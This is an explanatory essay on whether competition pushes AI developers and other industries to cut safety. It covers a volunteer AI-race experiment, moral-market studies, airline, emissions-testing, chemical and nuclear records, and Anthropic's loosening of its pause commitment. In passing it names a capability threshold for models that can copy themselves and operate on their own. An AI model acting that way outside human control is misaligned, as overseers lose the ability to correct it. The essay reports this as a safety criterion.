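Competition between states can favour speed as readily as safety. Suppose that the first country with a very capable AI system gains a military or commercial advantage that benefits all its firms. In the two-bloc example, each firm's growth would then rise with the careless share of its bloc, 1 − *x*, instead of the careful share. With growth factors of 1 + (1 − *x*) for careful firms and 1.2 + (1 − *x*) for careless ones, the overall careful share falls from 50 to 41 percent in a year, because careful firms grow more slowly than careless ones within each bloc and the more careful bloc grows more slowly than the other.

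Waring, Wood and Szathmáry (2024) make a broader objection in *Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene*. They propose that competition between human groups has long favoured larger groups that exploit their surroundings more intensively. Rules for managing a resource tend to appear later, once a society is large enough to control all of it. Fines for pollution, for example, are stronger within nations than between them. The paper is about the global environment, but its argument also applies to any hazard that crosses borders.

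A global problem would need global rules, and selection between groups could refine those rules only if many global societies competed, each with its own planet. Waring and colleagues write that "we have only one patch." The groups that do compete each cover only part of the world, and their competition favours taking more of the resources they share. It may also favour traits useful in conflict, as the wars and rivalries that produced nuclear weapons did. Waring told Nautilus that humanity also has no societies on neighbouring planets whose mistakes it could study, and must succeed on the first attempt at something that usually takes several.

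For AI, this means a bloc whose firms cooperate perfectly could still impose a catastrophic risk on everyone else. Stronger cooperation inside the bloc might increase the danger, since Waring and colleagues expect competition between societies to increase both unity within them and hostility between them.

They also expect selection to work much faster on companies than on countries. The world has around 200 nations, which last about 250 years on average, and an estimated 300 million companies, which last less than 20. A country has some reason to preserve the resources in its territory, whereas a company without territory gains from growth wherever the damage falls. There are too few frontier developers for that speed to apply to them directly, but the contrast suggests that business practices can change several times before competition between countries affects national rules.

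Waring and colleagues leave open the possibility of global rules. They point to existing agreements such as the Montreal Protocol on ozone, and they acknowledge that the models behind their argument omit foresight. They claim that people would have to create such institutions without help from selection between groups, and probably against its pressure.

### Designing institutions without waiting for selection

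*Agentic processes in cultural evolution* (Richerson, Boyd and Efferson, 2024) gives foresight a much larger role. It distinguishes blind processes, such as natural selection and chance, from agentic ones, in which people deliberately invent, choose and copy. For example, governments founded the League of Nations and the United Nations to avoid further world wars, without waiting for selection to favour peaceful planets over warlike ones. Richerson and colleagues compare such policies to artificial selection by breeders, and admit that the policies have only partly succeeded so far.

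Richerson and colleagues also describe how people deliberately change rules. Someone proposes a new rule, for public-spirited or selfish reasons, and tries to recruit supporters. Opponents defend the existing rule, whose advantages and drawbacks people know better and around which they have built their businesses. The proposal succeeds when its supporters hold most of the power, whether or not they are a majority. Opinion can shift gradually for years without any effect and then change a rule suddenly. In their example of climate policy, polls show majority support for action, but the fossil fuel industry can still block much of it.

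This answers the claim that global rules need competing planets, but it raises the problem of power again. The companies and governments that lead in AI have the most to lose from a common rule, at least in the short run, and are the best placed to block one. They may still support one if they fear the race more than they value their lead, as Hassabis and Amodei suggested when they spoke about a pause.

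How a reform spreads also depends on whom it targets first. Richerson and colleagues note that a new institution aimed at people who already favour change gets quick results but persuades few others. One aimed at reluctant people changes fewer minds at first, but each convert does more to bring the rest along. By this reasoning, persuading a developer known for its speed to accept a safety rule could influence the industry more than getting another promise from a cautious one.

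Deliberate design can also recover some of the trial and error that seems impossible with only one planet. Harré recommends that several jurisdictions try different rules at the same time, so that others can copy what works. That could show within a few years which ways of reporting accidents or inspecting laboratories are practical. It would show much less about which rules prevent a catastrophe, because every jurisdiction could go years without one, even those with bad rules.

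## Do people cut safety when they fall behind? Evidence from experiments

People who worry about an AI race expect a developer that falls behind to cut safety, and the race models assume that it won't if the risk to itself is large enough. Experimenters can test both ideas by paying volunteers to compete.

### A race between two volunteers

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, who helped build the model of short and long races, turned a version of it into an online game. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, pairs of strangers play companies competing for technological supremacy. In each round, each player chooses either safe development, which moves their company forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moves it 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average.

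The company with the most steps wins 100 points, worth £2. Players also earn between 0.6 and 2.4 points per round, and always earn more by choosing unsafe development. However, only the winner can suffer a setback, and a winner who made unsafe choices may lose everything earned in the race this way. The probability of a setback is the share of rounds in which they chose unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who chose unsafe development in six of nine rounds has a 40 percent risk.

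The table shows the average earnings, in points, of players who make the same choice in every round.

| Own choice and opponent's choice | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe against safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe against safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Safe against unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Unsafe against unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

At a maximum risk of 10 percent, two unsafe players earn slightly more than two safe ones. At 60 and 90 percent, two unsafe players earn far less, but each player still does best by matching the other, as in a stag hunt. Unsafe play is risk-dominant at 60 percent and safe play at 90 percent, so a player who understood the payoffs but had no idea what the opponent would do would be much more careful at 90 percent than at 60.

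Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main predictions before collecting the data. They expected volunteers to play more safely at 90 percent than at 60 percent, but after the first round, both groups chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time. They also expected a volunteer's taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict unsafe play, but it didn't.

Players who faced a maximum risk of 10 percent chose unsafe development more often, 64 percent of the time. But Fernández Domingos and Han added this group only after seeing the first results. About 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent of the group that faced a maximum risk of 60 percent. The difference in unsafe choices is not statistically significant in regressions that control for players' backgrounds.

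Unlike the teams in the race models, these players hardly reacted when their private risk rose by half, perhaps because the calculation was hard or £2 was too little to justify the effort.

### What players responded to

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. Such exploratory results are more likely to be flukes, because researchers choose what to test after seeing the data. The table shows how strongly each factor was associated with an unsafe choice in three of their regressions. A positive number means unsafe choices were more likely, and *p* is the probability of finding an association at least that strong if none really existed.

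| Factor | Exploratory regression | Same, without first-round choice | Preregistered regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent's last choice was unsafe | 0.607 (*p* = 0.002) | 0.640 (*p* = 0.001) | 0.282 (*p* = 0.057) |
| Each step ahead of the opponent | −0.296 (*p* = 0.048) | −0.238 (*p* = 0.113) | −0.286 (*p* = 0.064) |
| Player's own last choice was unsafe | −0.193 (not significant) | −0.173 (not significant) | −0.620 (*p* < 0.001) |
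| Player's first choice was unsafe | 0.217 (*p* < 0.1) | not included | not included |

Of these factors, the opponent's last choice has the most convincing evidence. A coefficient of 0.607 means that a player who would otherwise have an even chance of choosing unsafe development would choose it about 65 percent of the time after the opponent made an unsafe move. In the preregistered regression, the figure is only 57 percent, and the effect narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (*p* below 0.05). That regression also adjusts for each pair's overall tendency toward unsafe play, and this adjustment may hide some of the players' influence on each other.

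The evidence for an effect of falling behind, which the paper's title refers to, is less robust. The association is significant in only one of these three regressions, and the coefficients in the table apply only when both players have just chosen safe development. After a player's own unsafe move, the estimate becomes positive, at about +0.2, meaning that players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose unsafe development again. A simpler regression that averages over these situations also links being ahead with more unsafe play, but not significantly.

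This doesn't prove that falling behind has no effect. Players who like unsafe development tend to get ahead by choosing it, which could hide a tendency for other players to take risks when they are behind. Fernández Domingos and Han also cite earlier experiments on contests, in which people often took more risks when they had little chance of winning. But their own data are better evidence that players match a rival's carelessness than that players become careless when they fall behind.

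### Fitting a model to the players

To explain the results, Fernández Domingos and Han used an evolutionary model with the same four strategies as *Humans Are More Diverse*. In one of them, a player starts unsafe and then copies the opponent. This player easily exploits opponents who are always safe, choosing unsafe development once, then playing safe and winning by half a step with hardly any risk of a setback.

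At a maximum risk of 90 percent, conditionally safe play does best because only winners can suffer a setback in this game. Against an unsafe opponent, a conditionally safe player falls half a step behind in the first round and never catches up, so it avoids that risk. A real developer that copied a reckless rival could still have accidents of its own, even if it stayed behind.

The model fits the volunteers' behaviour only if its players pay little attention to how much others earn. If higher-earning strategies spread quickly, the model predicts almost no unsafe play at 90 percent, but the volunteers chose unsafe development more than half the time. In the best fit, a player has a 62 percent chance of copying someone who earns 50 points more, compared with 50 percent by pure chance. The volunteers also played only one race each, so they could not copy the winners of earlier races. The fit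 is therefore weak evidence that unsafe strategies spread by imitation.

Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policy should reduce competitive pressure. But every volunteer in their experiment had a rival, so it can't show how much of the unsafe play competition caused. A player working alone toward the same prize might also have chosen the option that paid more in each round. Other experiments compare people with and without competition, but none is about an AI race.

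### Mice, markets and repetition

Falk and Szech (2013), in *Morals and Markets*, asked people to choose between money and the life of a mouse. Some decided alone, while others traded in a market where each completed sale killed a mouse. People in the market were much more willing to let a mouse die than those who decided alone.

*Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir, 2020) reports that 46 percent of people who decided alone accepted €10 in exchange for the mouse's death. When a buyer and a seller bargained over €20, 72 percent of sellers accepted €10 or less. The share was 76 percent in a larger market with nine sellers and seven buyers, according to Common Cause Foundation's *The Mouse Paradigm*. In that market, up to two sellers could refuse to trade without saving any mice, because the buyers could go to the other seven. A careful AI developer may similarly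 worry that holding back would not prevent harm if it expects a rival to release a dangerous system anyway.

Breyer and Weimann (2015), in *Of morals, markets and mice*, objected that Falk and Szech had drawn broad conclusions from results open to more than one interpretation. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir criticized the comparison because people who decided alone made one decision, whereas those in the market traded ten times and Falk and Szech counted each trader's lowest price.

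To separate the two effects, Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir ran an experiment with 666 participants in Zurich. Participants could take up to 20 Swiss francs for themselves or let the experimenters donate 60 francs for a leprosy patient's surgery. The table shows how many would give up the donation for 10 francs or less, again using each person's lowest price.

| | One decision | Ten decisions |
|---|---|---|
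| Deciding alone | 41% | 69% |
| Bargaining in a market | 42% | 75% |

The market did not significantly change the share in either column, but repetition raised it substantially. Part of this increase comes from counting each person's lowest price, which a single lapse in ten rounds can lower. Based on each person's median price instead, the share after ten decisions was 57 percent both alone and in the market, still clearly above 41 percent.

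AI developers also make such decisions with every new model, whether or not they have rivals. If conduct slips in some rounds even without competition, a decline in a developer's standards over several releases is not by itself evidence that rivals caused it. When one careless release could cause a disaster, a developer's worst decision may matter more than its typical one.

### When a safer product is for sale

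Traders in the mouse experiment could avoid the harm only by refusing to trade, but an AI developer can usually sell a safer product at a higher cost. *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (Bartling, Weber and Yao, 2015) studied a market with the option of a safer, costlier product and found that many firms and consumers persistently chose to avoid harm.

An earlier working paper by Bartling and Weber (2013) describes the Swiss part of the experiment. Six firms sold to five consumers for 24 rounds. Each firm offered either a harmful product, which cost nothing to make but took 60 points from a bystander, or a fair product, which cost 10 points to make and harmed nobody. Both were worth 50 points to the buyer, so purely selfish firms and consumers would have traded only harmful products.

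Of the products sold, 44 percent were fair, and this share changed little. By the final rounds, fair products sold for about 5 points more than harmful ones, so buyers and sellers split the extra cost roughly equally. When Bartling and Weber increased the number of firms to eight, prices fell, but the fair share rose to 54 percent. The rise was not statistically significant, so the safest conclusion is that stronger competition did not visibly reduce the fair share. Bartling and Weber suggest that lower prices may have made buyers more willing to pay to protect the bystander.

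In another version, consumers had to pay 1 point to learn which products were harmful. They paid 42 percent of the time, and the share of fair products was 40 percent, not significantly lower than before. Buyers of AI can't buy such reliable information about its dangers. The experiment shows that some people will pay to avoid harm, but not that firms run by such people would survive, because firms in the experiment couldn't go bankrupt or lose investors.

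The results also differed by country, with harmful products taking a significantly larger market share in China than in Switzerland. Bartling, Weber and Yao (2014) report that consumers in both countries showed less social concern in the market than people choosing individually, and that this gap was much smaller in Switzerland. In later experiments, participants discussed the products' harmful side effects before trading. Bartling told the University of Zurich that this significantly increased the market share of fair products in both countries, to nearly 50 percent in China.

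### Forty-five experiments at once

A single experiment can mislead because its result may depend on details of the design. To find out how much this matters, Huber, Dreber and colleagues asked independent research teams to design experiments on whether competition affects moral behaviour (*Competition and moral behavior*, 2023). Huber and colleagues ran 45 of the designs online with 18,123 participants, each randomly assigned to one design, either with or without competition.

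In one design, participants solved puzzles and reported their own scores, so they could cheat. Everyone received 10 pence per reported answer, and those in the competitive version got another 70 pence if they reported more than a randomly chosen rival. In another design, participants competed for a £10 bonus and then decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity.

On average, competition made conduct slightly worse, by 0.085 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval, 0.022 to 0.147). If conduct follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen competitor would behave worse than a randomly chosen non-competitor about 52 percent of the time. The average effect shrinks to 0.063 standard deviations when four designs are excluded because their dropout rates differed with and without competition. The half of the designs that other teams rated highest showed no clear evidence of any effect.

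Results varied across the designs far more than chance would explain. In the main analysis, eight designs found that competition worsened conduct by a statistically significant amount, and two found that it improved conduct. Based on the estimated spread, the true effect of competition would be to improve conduct in roughly three out of ten such designs. It is hard to say whether AI development resembles the designs in which competition worsens conduct or those in which it improves it. In 26 designs, as in an AI race, a participant's moral conduct affected the chance of winning. Huber and colleagues found no clear sign that this feature changed the result, but they had too few designs to rule out a moderate difference.

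### From volunteers to boards and governments

The volunteers in the AI race experiment earned £2 for about twenty minutes, plus a bonus of at most £5. With so little money at stake, some may have taken risks just to win. A board deciding whether to release a model has months to deliberate, legal advice and far more to lose, which could make it more careful. But it also faces pressure the volunteers didn't, because it answers to investors who can replace it.

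The experiment resembles competition between governments even less. Players saw their opponent's last choice, accumulated risk and exact position after every round, whereas a government has to estimate a rival country's progress from incomplete intelligence. The tendency to match unsafe moves might be weaker if a rival's moves are hidden, or stronger if each side assumes the worst, but the experiment doesn't test either possibility.

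A player's setback in the race also harmed no one else. In the product market experiment, bystanders could lose money, but the firms were not racing to finish first. A closer test of the fears about AI would combine a race with harm to outsiders, and compare players who have a rival with players who don't.

Even so, the AI race experiment shows that people with an ordinary appetite for risk can often choose unsafe development. How AI developers responded when rivals overtook them is more direct evidence, although it lacks a control group.

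## Has competition worn down safety in other industries?

Researchers have studied what happens to safety when competitive pressure rises, using long records of accidents, inspections and pollution from airlines, garages, chemical firms, car makers and power companies. None of these industries closely resembles AI, but together they show under what conditions safety held up or slipped.

### Airlines with thin profits

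Until 1978, the US government controlled the fares and routes of American airlines. When it stopped, many people feared that price competition would lead airlines to spend less on maintenance and training. But the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) continued to set and enforce safety standards after deregulation.

In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) compared the accidents of 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986 with their profits in the previous year. An accident here means a death, a serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft. When an airline's operating margin (profit before interest and tax, as a share of revenue) was 7.6 percentage points higher, its accident rate was about 7 percent lower. Good managers might be good at both profits and safety, so Rose also compared each airline with itself in other years, and the link became stronger. By those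 estimates, a 7.6-point fall in the margin goes with about 23 percent more accidents at a small airline, 15 percent more at a medium-sized one and 5 percent more at one of the largest, though the last figure could easily be chance.

Competition that reduces profits could therefore make some airlines less safe. Yet Rose found no rise in accident risk after deregulation. Worldwide, the risk of dying on a commercial flight fell from one death per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–77 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–22, according to MIT News' *Study*. This fall doesn't prove that competition was harmless, because better technology explains much of it and safety might have improved even faster without competition.

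Rose suggests that the largest airlines may have kept up their safety spending in bad years because the FAA watched them more closely or because they could raise money more easily. *Flying safe* (Khadivar, Fardnia and Walker, 2025) reviews research showing that new entrants to the American market had poorer safety records than established airlines in the early 1990s.

Later work supports the link to financial pressure, with some complications. *Economic Pressures on Airlines’ Safety Performance* (Stamolampros, 2022) covers accidents and serious incidents at US airlines from 1990 to 2014. A 10 percent rise in the price of jet fuel was followed three months later by an 8 to 9 percent increase in these events. Breaches of workplace safety rules also rose with fuel prices, which suggests managers were cutting corners. Accidents tended to be rarer when a few airlines gained a larger share of the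 market, but this association narrowly missed statistical significance.

BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines’ profitability and their accident rates* describes research on 133 airlines that found accidents were most likely when profits were close to their target. Airlines far above or far below the target were safer, so poor profits may not be the most dangerous condition. Companies are probably most tempted to save a little on safety when that would be enough to reach their target.

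Passengers seem to have put little pressure on airlines to be safe. Savage (2012), in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, notes that airlines rarely mention safety in their advertising and that the safety records of similar airlines are usually impossible to tell apart. Stamolampros cites an estimate that a crash costs an airline only about 1 percent of its market value. After a DC-10 crashed in Chicago in 1979, airlines that flew the same model gained market share. Governments appear to matter more. Khadivar and colleagues found in data from seventy countries that airlines were safer where law enforcement was stronger.

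### Customers who want a lenient inspector

New York State requires emissions tests for cars and licenses private garages to do them. The state fixes the price, so garages can't compete by charging less. They earn far more from repairs than from tests, and drivers whose cars fail are 11 percent less likely to return the next year. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce et al., 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010 to see whether garages with more rivals were more lenient.

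Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, after allowing for each car's model, age, mileage and neighbourhood. Only 7 percent of cars fail, so this is a little more than one extra pass for every hundred failures. The first rival had about three times that effect.

Bennett and colleagues could check whether leniency rose where cheating was easiest and most rewarding, though they didn't observe the cheating directly. Mechanics can cheat by erasing the fault codes stored in a car's computer, and the state's rules made this easier with cars built before 2001.

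| Tests | Rise in pass rate for each nearby rival (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Cars from 1996–2000 | 0.25 |
| Cars from 2001 or later | About 0 |
| Established facilities | 0.07 |
| Facilities in their first year | 0.29 |
| Ordinary cars | 0.11 |
| Luxury cars, whose owners switch garages less | About 0 |

Facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when rivals were nearby. New entrants responded most to nearby rivals. About three-quarters of them stopped testing within two years, so they had to win customers quickly. The risk of punishment was low. In 2010 the state revoked or suspended 175 licences, equal to about 1.5 percent of the facilities in the study.

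But competition added only a little to a much larger fraud problem. Earlier studies of older tests estimated that garages fraudulently passed 20 to 50 percent of cars that should have failed.

The garages gave drivers what they wanted at the expense of people who breathed the pollution. Competition had the opposite effect among car makers, whose customers may want a cleaner product. In *Environmental Preferences and Technological Choices*, Aghion, Bénabou and colleagues (2023) examined patents from 7,060 firms in 25 countries. Firms that sold to more environmentally minded buyers developed more clean technology, especially where competition was strong. Aghion and colleagues explain that a greener car lets a firm avoid competing on price alone. However, patents measure invention, so this doesn't show that the cars on the road became cleaner.

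In a broader study of corporate misconduct, firms under competitive pressure also tended to spend more on safety and have fewer injuries (*Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023). Firms that misbehaved went on to do worse in their markets, but the effect was significant only where they faced competitive pressure. Customers can punish a careless firm only if they find out what it did and can switch to another firm.

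### A shared reputation, with and without penalties

Competing companies sometimes try to hold themselves to common safety standards. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. Most people didn't distinguish one company from another, so a careful firm could do little to protect its own reputation. In 1989 the industry's American trade association created Responsible Care, a programme of more than a hundred management practices that every member had to adopt.

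The practices specified what firms should do, such as work to reduce waste, but not how much they should achieve. Members assessed their own progress, and at the time of the study described here, the association had never expelled anyone for falling short. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) evaluated the programme using the toxic emissions of 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996, weighting each chemical by its toxicity and comparing plants of similar size in the same line of business.

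King and Lenox found no evidence that members improved faster than other firms. Companies with higher emissions than their peers were also more likely to belong. A dirty firm could use its membership to look as responsible as a clean one, which gave it less reason to improve. The industry was becoming cleaner overall, but Lenox attributed this mainly to public pressure and more efficient production (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, Duke Chronicle, 2002).

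The programme seems to have worked better against accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 chemical plants between 1988 and 2001 and found that membership reduced accidents, after adjusting for the fact that firms chose whether to join. A companion study of pollution by the same researchers found the programme counterproductive, according to a review by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013). The difference may be because an explosion injures a firm's own workers and halts its production, whereas routine emissions do the firm much less harm.

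*Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* reports that Responsible Care has required independent certification since 2005. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King argues that successful programmes usually have such checks and also rely on pressure from governments or campaigners to discipline their members.

After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, the American nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect plants and raise standards. In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees drew on more than a hundred interviews to describe the appalling safety practices before the accident and INPO's part in changing them. INPO could also call on a regulator with the power to close plants. King and Lenox report that INPO twice gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission its own assessment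 of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

INPO may not deserve all the credit, because government rules and enforcement also became stricter after the accident, as The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* points out. Unlike chemical firms, most of the operators were utilities that sold electricity at regulated prices in their own territories, so a company that spent more on safety didn't lose customers to one that spent less.

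### Reactors that earn nothing while idle

That protection weakened from the late 1990s, when many American states opened their electricity markets to competition. Utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent companies whose income depended on market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety.

Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) compared changes at the reactors that were sold with changes at those that were not, and found that safety improved after the sales. Lei and Tsai's *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019) corrected several problems in the data on unplanned emergency shutdowns, a standard measure of reactor safety, and found a much smaller improvement, which was no longer statistically significant when 2008 and 2009 were excluded. Hausman published a reply. Neither side found that competition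 had made reactors less safe.

The likely reason is that a reactor earns no revenue while it is shut down. In a summary of the research, Hausman explains that managers in a competitive market have an interest in avoiding safety incidents. Measuring safety by shutdowns therefore favours profit-seeking owners, because preventing shutdowns raises both safety and revenue. Shutdowns are a weaker measure of precautions against a meltdown, which might never pay for themselves during a manager's career. The benefits of competition also varied by country. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson, 2019) associates market liberalisation with large gains in reactor reliability in the United States and Canada, but with small gains or none elsewhere.

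edie's *New report reveals energy deregulation will not necessarily cause nuclear danger* describes an American review of deregulation in aviation, railways and British nuclear power. The reviewers found no widespread lapses in safety, but warned that rapid staff cuts and reorganisation could cause problems during the transition.

### How far AI meets the conditions

The table compares the cases on the conditions that seem to separate them.

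| Case | What happened to safety | Could outsiders see failures? | Who could make carelessness costly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines | Improved overall, but weaker at airlines short of money | Yes | Regulators, more than passengers |
| Emissions tests | Slipped as rivals increased | Rarely | State auditors, who punished few |
| Chemical emissions | Members improved no faster than others | In published data that few people read | Nobody within the programme |
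| Competitive nuclear power | Held steady or improved | Yes, when a reactor shut down | Regulators and the electricity market |
| Car makers | More clean inventions | Partly | Buyers who cared about pollution |

Customers soon notice when an AI system fails them, but a dangerous ability may go unnoticed until someone misuses it. A developer can therefore keep earning revenue from a model with a hidden flaw, whereas a nuclear plant operator loses revenue as soon as a reactor shuts down.

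AI buyers can push developers toward more safety or less, because some want reliability and others want fewer refusals. Buyers of clean cars and drivers who wanted to pass emissions tests had similarly opposing effects. The emissions tests also suggest a risk in the outside evaluation that Fudenberg and Koh recommend. If developers can choose among competing auditors, a strict auditor may lose clients, and new auditors may be the most lenient. A government could reduce this pressure by assigning auditors or by checking a sample of their work.

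Penalties are less certain in AI than in aviation or nuclear power. Both industries already had a specialised safety regulator when competition increased. AI regulation is much newer, and the White House Accord is voluntary. Liability gives only partial protection even in aviation, where the airline loses far less in a crash than the victims do.

AI developers probably share a reputation to some extent, as the nuclear operators did. But they compete for the same customers, so they have more to lose than the operators did by helping a rival or waiting for it to catch up on safety. Responsible Care is a closer precedent for voluntary cooperation, although it should be easier for a handful of frontier developers to watch one another than it was for more than a hundred chemical firms.

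The largest difference is how rarely the worst harms occur. Rose had 726 annual records, with an average of more than one accident in each. If a careful AI developer had a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a careless one had a 2 percent chance, five careful developers would have about a 60 percent chance of getting through a decade without a catastrophe, and five careless ones about 36 percent. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence of which kind of developer the industry had. The chemical and nuclear industries also reformed after disasters that they survived, and AI developers might not have that opportunity after a catastrophe.

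Less serious events could provide earlier evidence. In the 1980s, American airlines had about 3 accidents per million departures but reported 87 lesser incidents, such as near collisions. AI developers could likewise report cases in which a safeguard failed without causing harm. A company that looks harder for problems will find more of them, so a higher count would not necessarily mean worse safety. Among the largest airlines in Rose's data, higher profits were associated with more reported incidents, which may only reflect fuller reporting.

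## Have AI developers weakened safety commitments because of rivals?

AI developers don't yet have an accident record like the airlines', but several have published promises about what they will do if their models become dangerous. Some have since weakened those promises and named competition as a reason. Anthropic's promises are the easiest to track because it has kept every version of its safety policy online since 2023.

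### A promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's (2023) Responsible Scaling Policy, published that September, sorted models into AI Safety Levels. Level 2 covered the models of the day. Level 3 would cover models that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping people make biological weapons, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and operate on their own. Each level called for stronger protection than the one below against misuse and against theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

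Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models, or to delay releasing them, whenever its safeguards fell behind, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In a footnote, it wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous, explaining that it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom". It allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state's reckless development being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments.

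In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement responding to the British government, Anthropic said it was adopting the policy unilaterally and called the promise to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

### How the exception grew

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, traces how the emergency exception became an exception for ordinary competition. From the second version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* onwards, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. In the May 2025 edition, the company reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger. If it did lower its safeguards, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own, and to press the US government for regulation.

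Other changes had no obvious connection with rivals. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the maximum gap between tests from three months to six, because the shorter deadline had led teams to test often rather than well. Anthropic (2026) also admits that it finished one round of tests three days late and left basic techniques out of others.

In May 2025, the month it first activated Level 3 safeguards, Anthropic decided that these safeguards didn't have to stop theft by employees with access to model weights. It explained that few employees could steal a model and that outsiders were more likely to get dangerous help by tricking the public version. The commentator thezvi complains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that requirements changed when they became inconvenient, and the timing of this change fits that complaint.

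### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its entire *Responsible Scaling Policy* with version 3.0, which no longer contains the general promise to pause. The company said it would keep its Level 3 protections whatever its rivals did. But it moved more demanding measures, such as security strong enough to stop theft by foreign governments, to a list of recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't promise to follow alone. It also promised to publish non-binding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the overall risk from its models.

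Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top research teams. It makes no such promise for the case in the last row of the table.

| Anthropic's position | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
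| It has strong evidence that every rival with such a model has contained the risk | To delay until its own protection is at least as good |
| A rival is close behind, with weak or unknown safeguards | No delay |

The last row is the situation that the race models describe. Anthropic says in the July 2026 edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it would "strongly consider" pausing in that case, but it has not committed to it.

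Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic has reversed its starting point. It used to plan for strong safeguards and reserve the right to weaken them if rivals were careless. It now plans for weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals are careful or far behind. The old policy resembled a conditionally safe team in the race models, while the new one is closer to a team that starts unsafe and then copies its opponent. The comparison is somewhat harsh because Anthropic's starting point includes real protections. But if every developer waits for strong evidence that its rivals are being careful, none has to strengthen its safeguards first.

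### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic argued mainly that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen, so the company was acting on a prediction rather than on experience of pausing and losing ground.

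In a post about the new version, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial didn't show that the risk was high either. Second, governments had done less than Anthropic had hoped and had turned their attention to competitiveness and growth. Third, some of the safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls the highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

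Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, adds that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason to deceive itself. If admitting that a model had crossed a threshold would trigger a pause of perhaps several years, staff would look for arguments that it had not. He thinks targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable. The Level 3 rules, for example, got many busy departments to cooperate on filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. He thought the target of protecting against state-backed attackers distorted planning because it was so far out of reach.

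Karnofsky also doubts that any frontier developer would pause for long because of such a policy. He expects that Anthropic would look alarmist if it paused, while its rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire staff.

### What the critics dispute

The critics whom thezvi quotes mainly complain that people had relied on Anthropic's promise to pause. Few of them think that it should have paused simply because it had said it would. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, once told a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". He now says that he was describing the conditions as they stood, not promising that they would never change. Oliver Habryka, a persistent critic of the company, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound Anthropic in advance. Habryka considers the old policy unworkable and agrees with dropping it, but he wants the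 company held to account for making the promise.

Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, concedes much of this. Thomas writes that many staff members, Thomas included, made the commitments sound more ironclad than they were, and calls this poor judgement.

thezvi also makes a more specific objection. The old exception applied only when a rival had crossed a threshold or was about to, and when Anthropic's own contribution to the risk was small. Under version 3.0, Anthropic may cross a threshold first and add a good deal of risk, provided that it isn't clearly far ahead. The careless conduct of rivals can't fully justify that, because the rivals need not have done anything careless yet.

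Broken promises also make the next one harder to believe, and in *Racing to Ruin* distrust keeps firms from stopping. But a promise that nobody expects a company to keep doesn't create much trust either. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, but came to think that honesty about it was better than a commitment Anthropic would not follow in practice. They still worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without publishing more about their risks.

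### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and shorter tests

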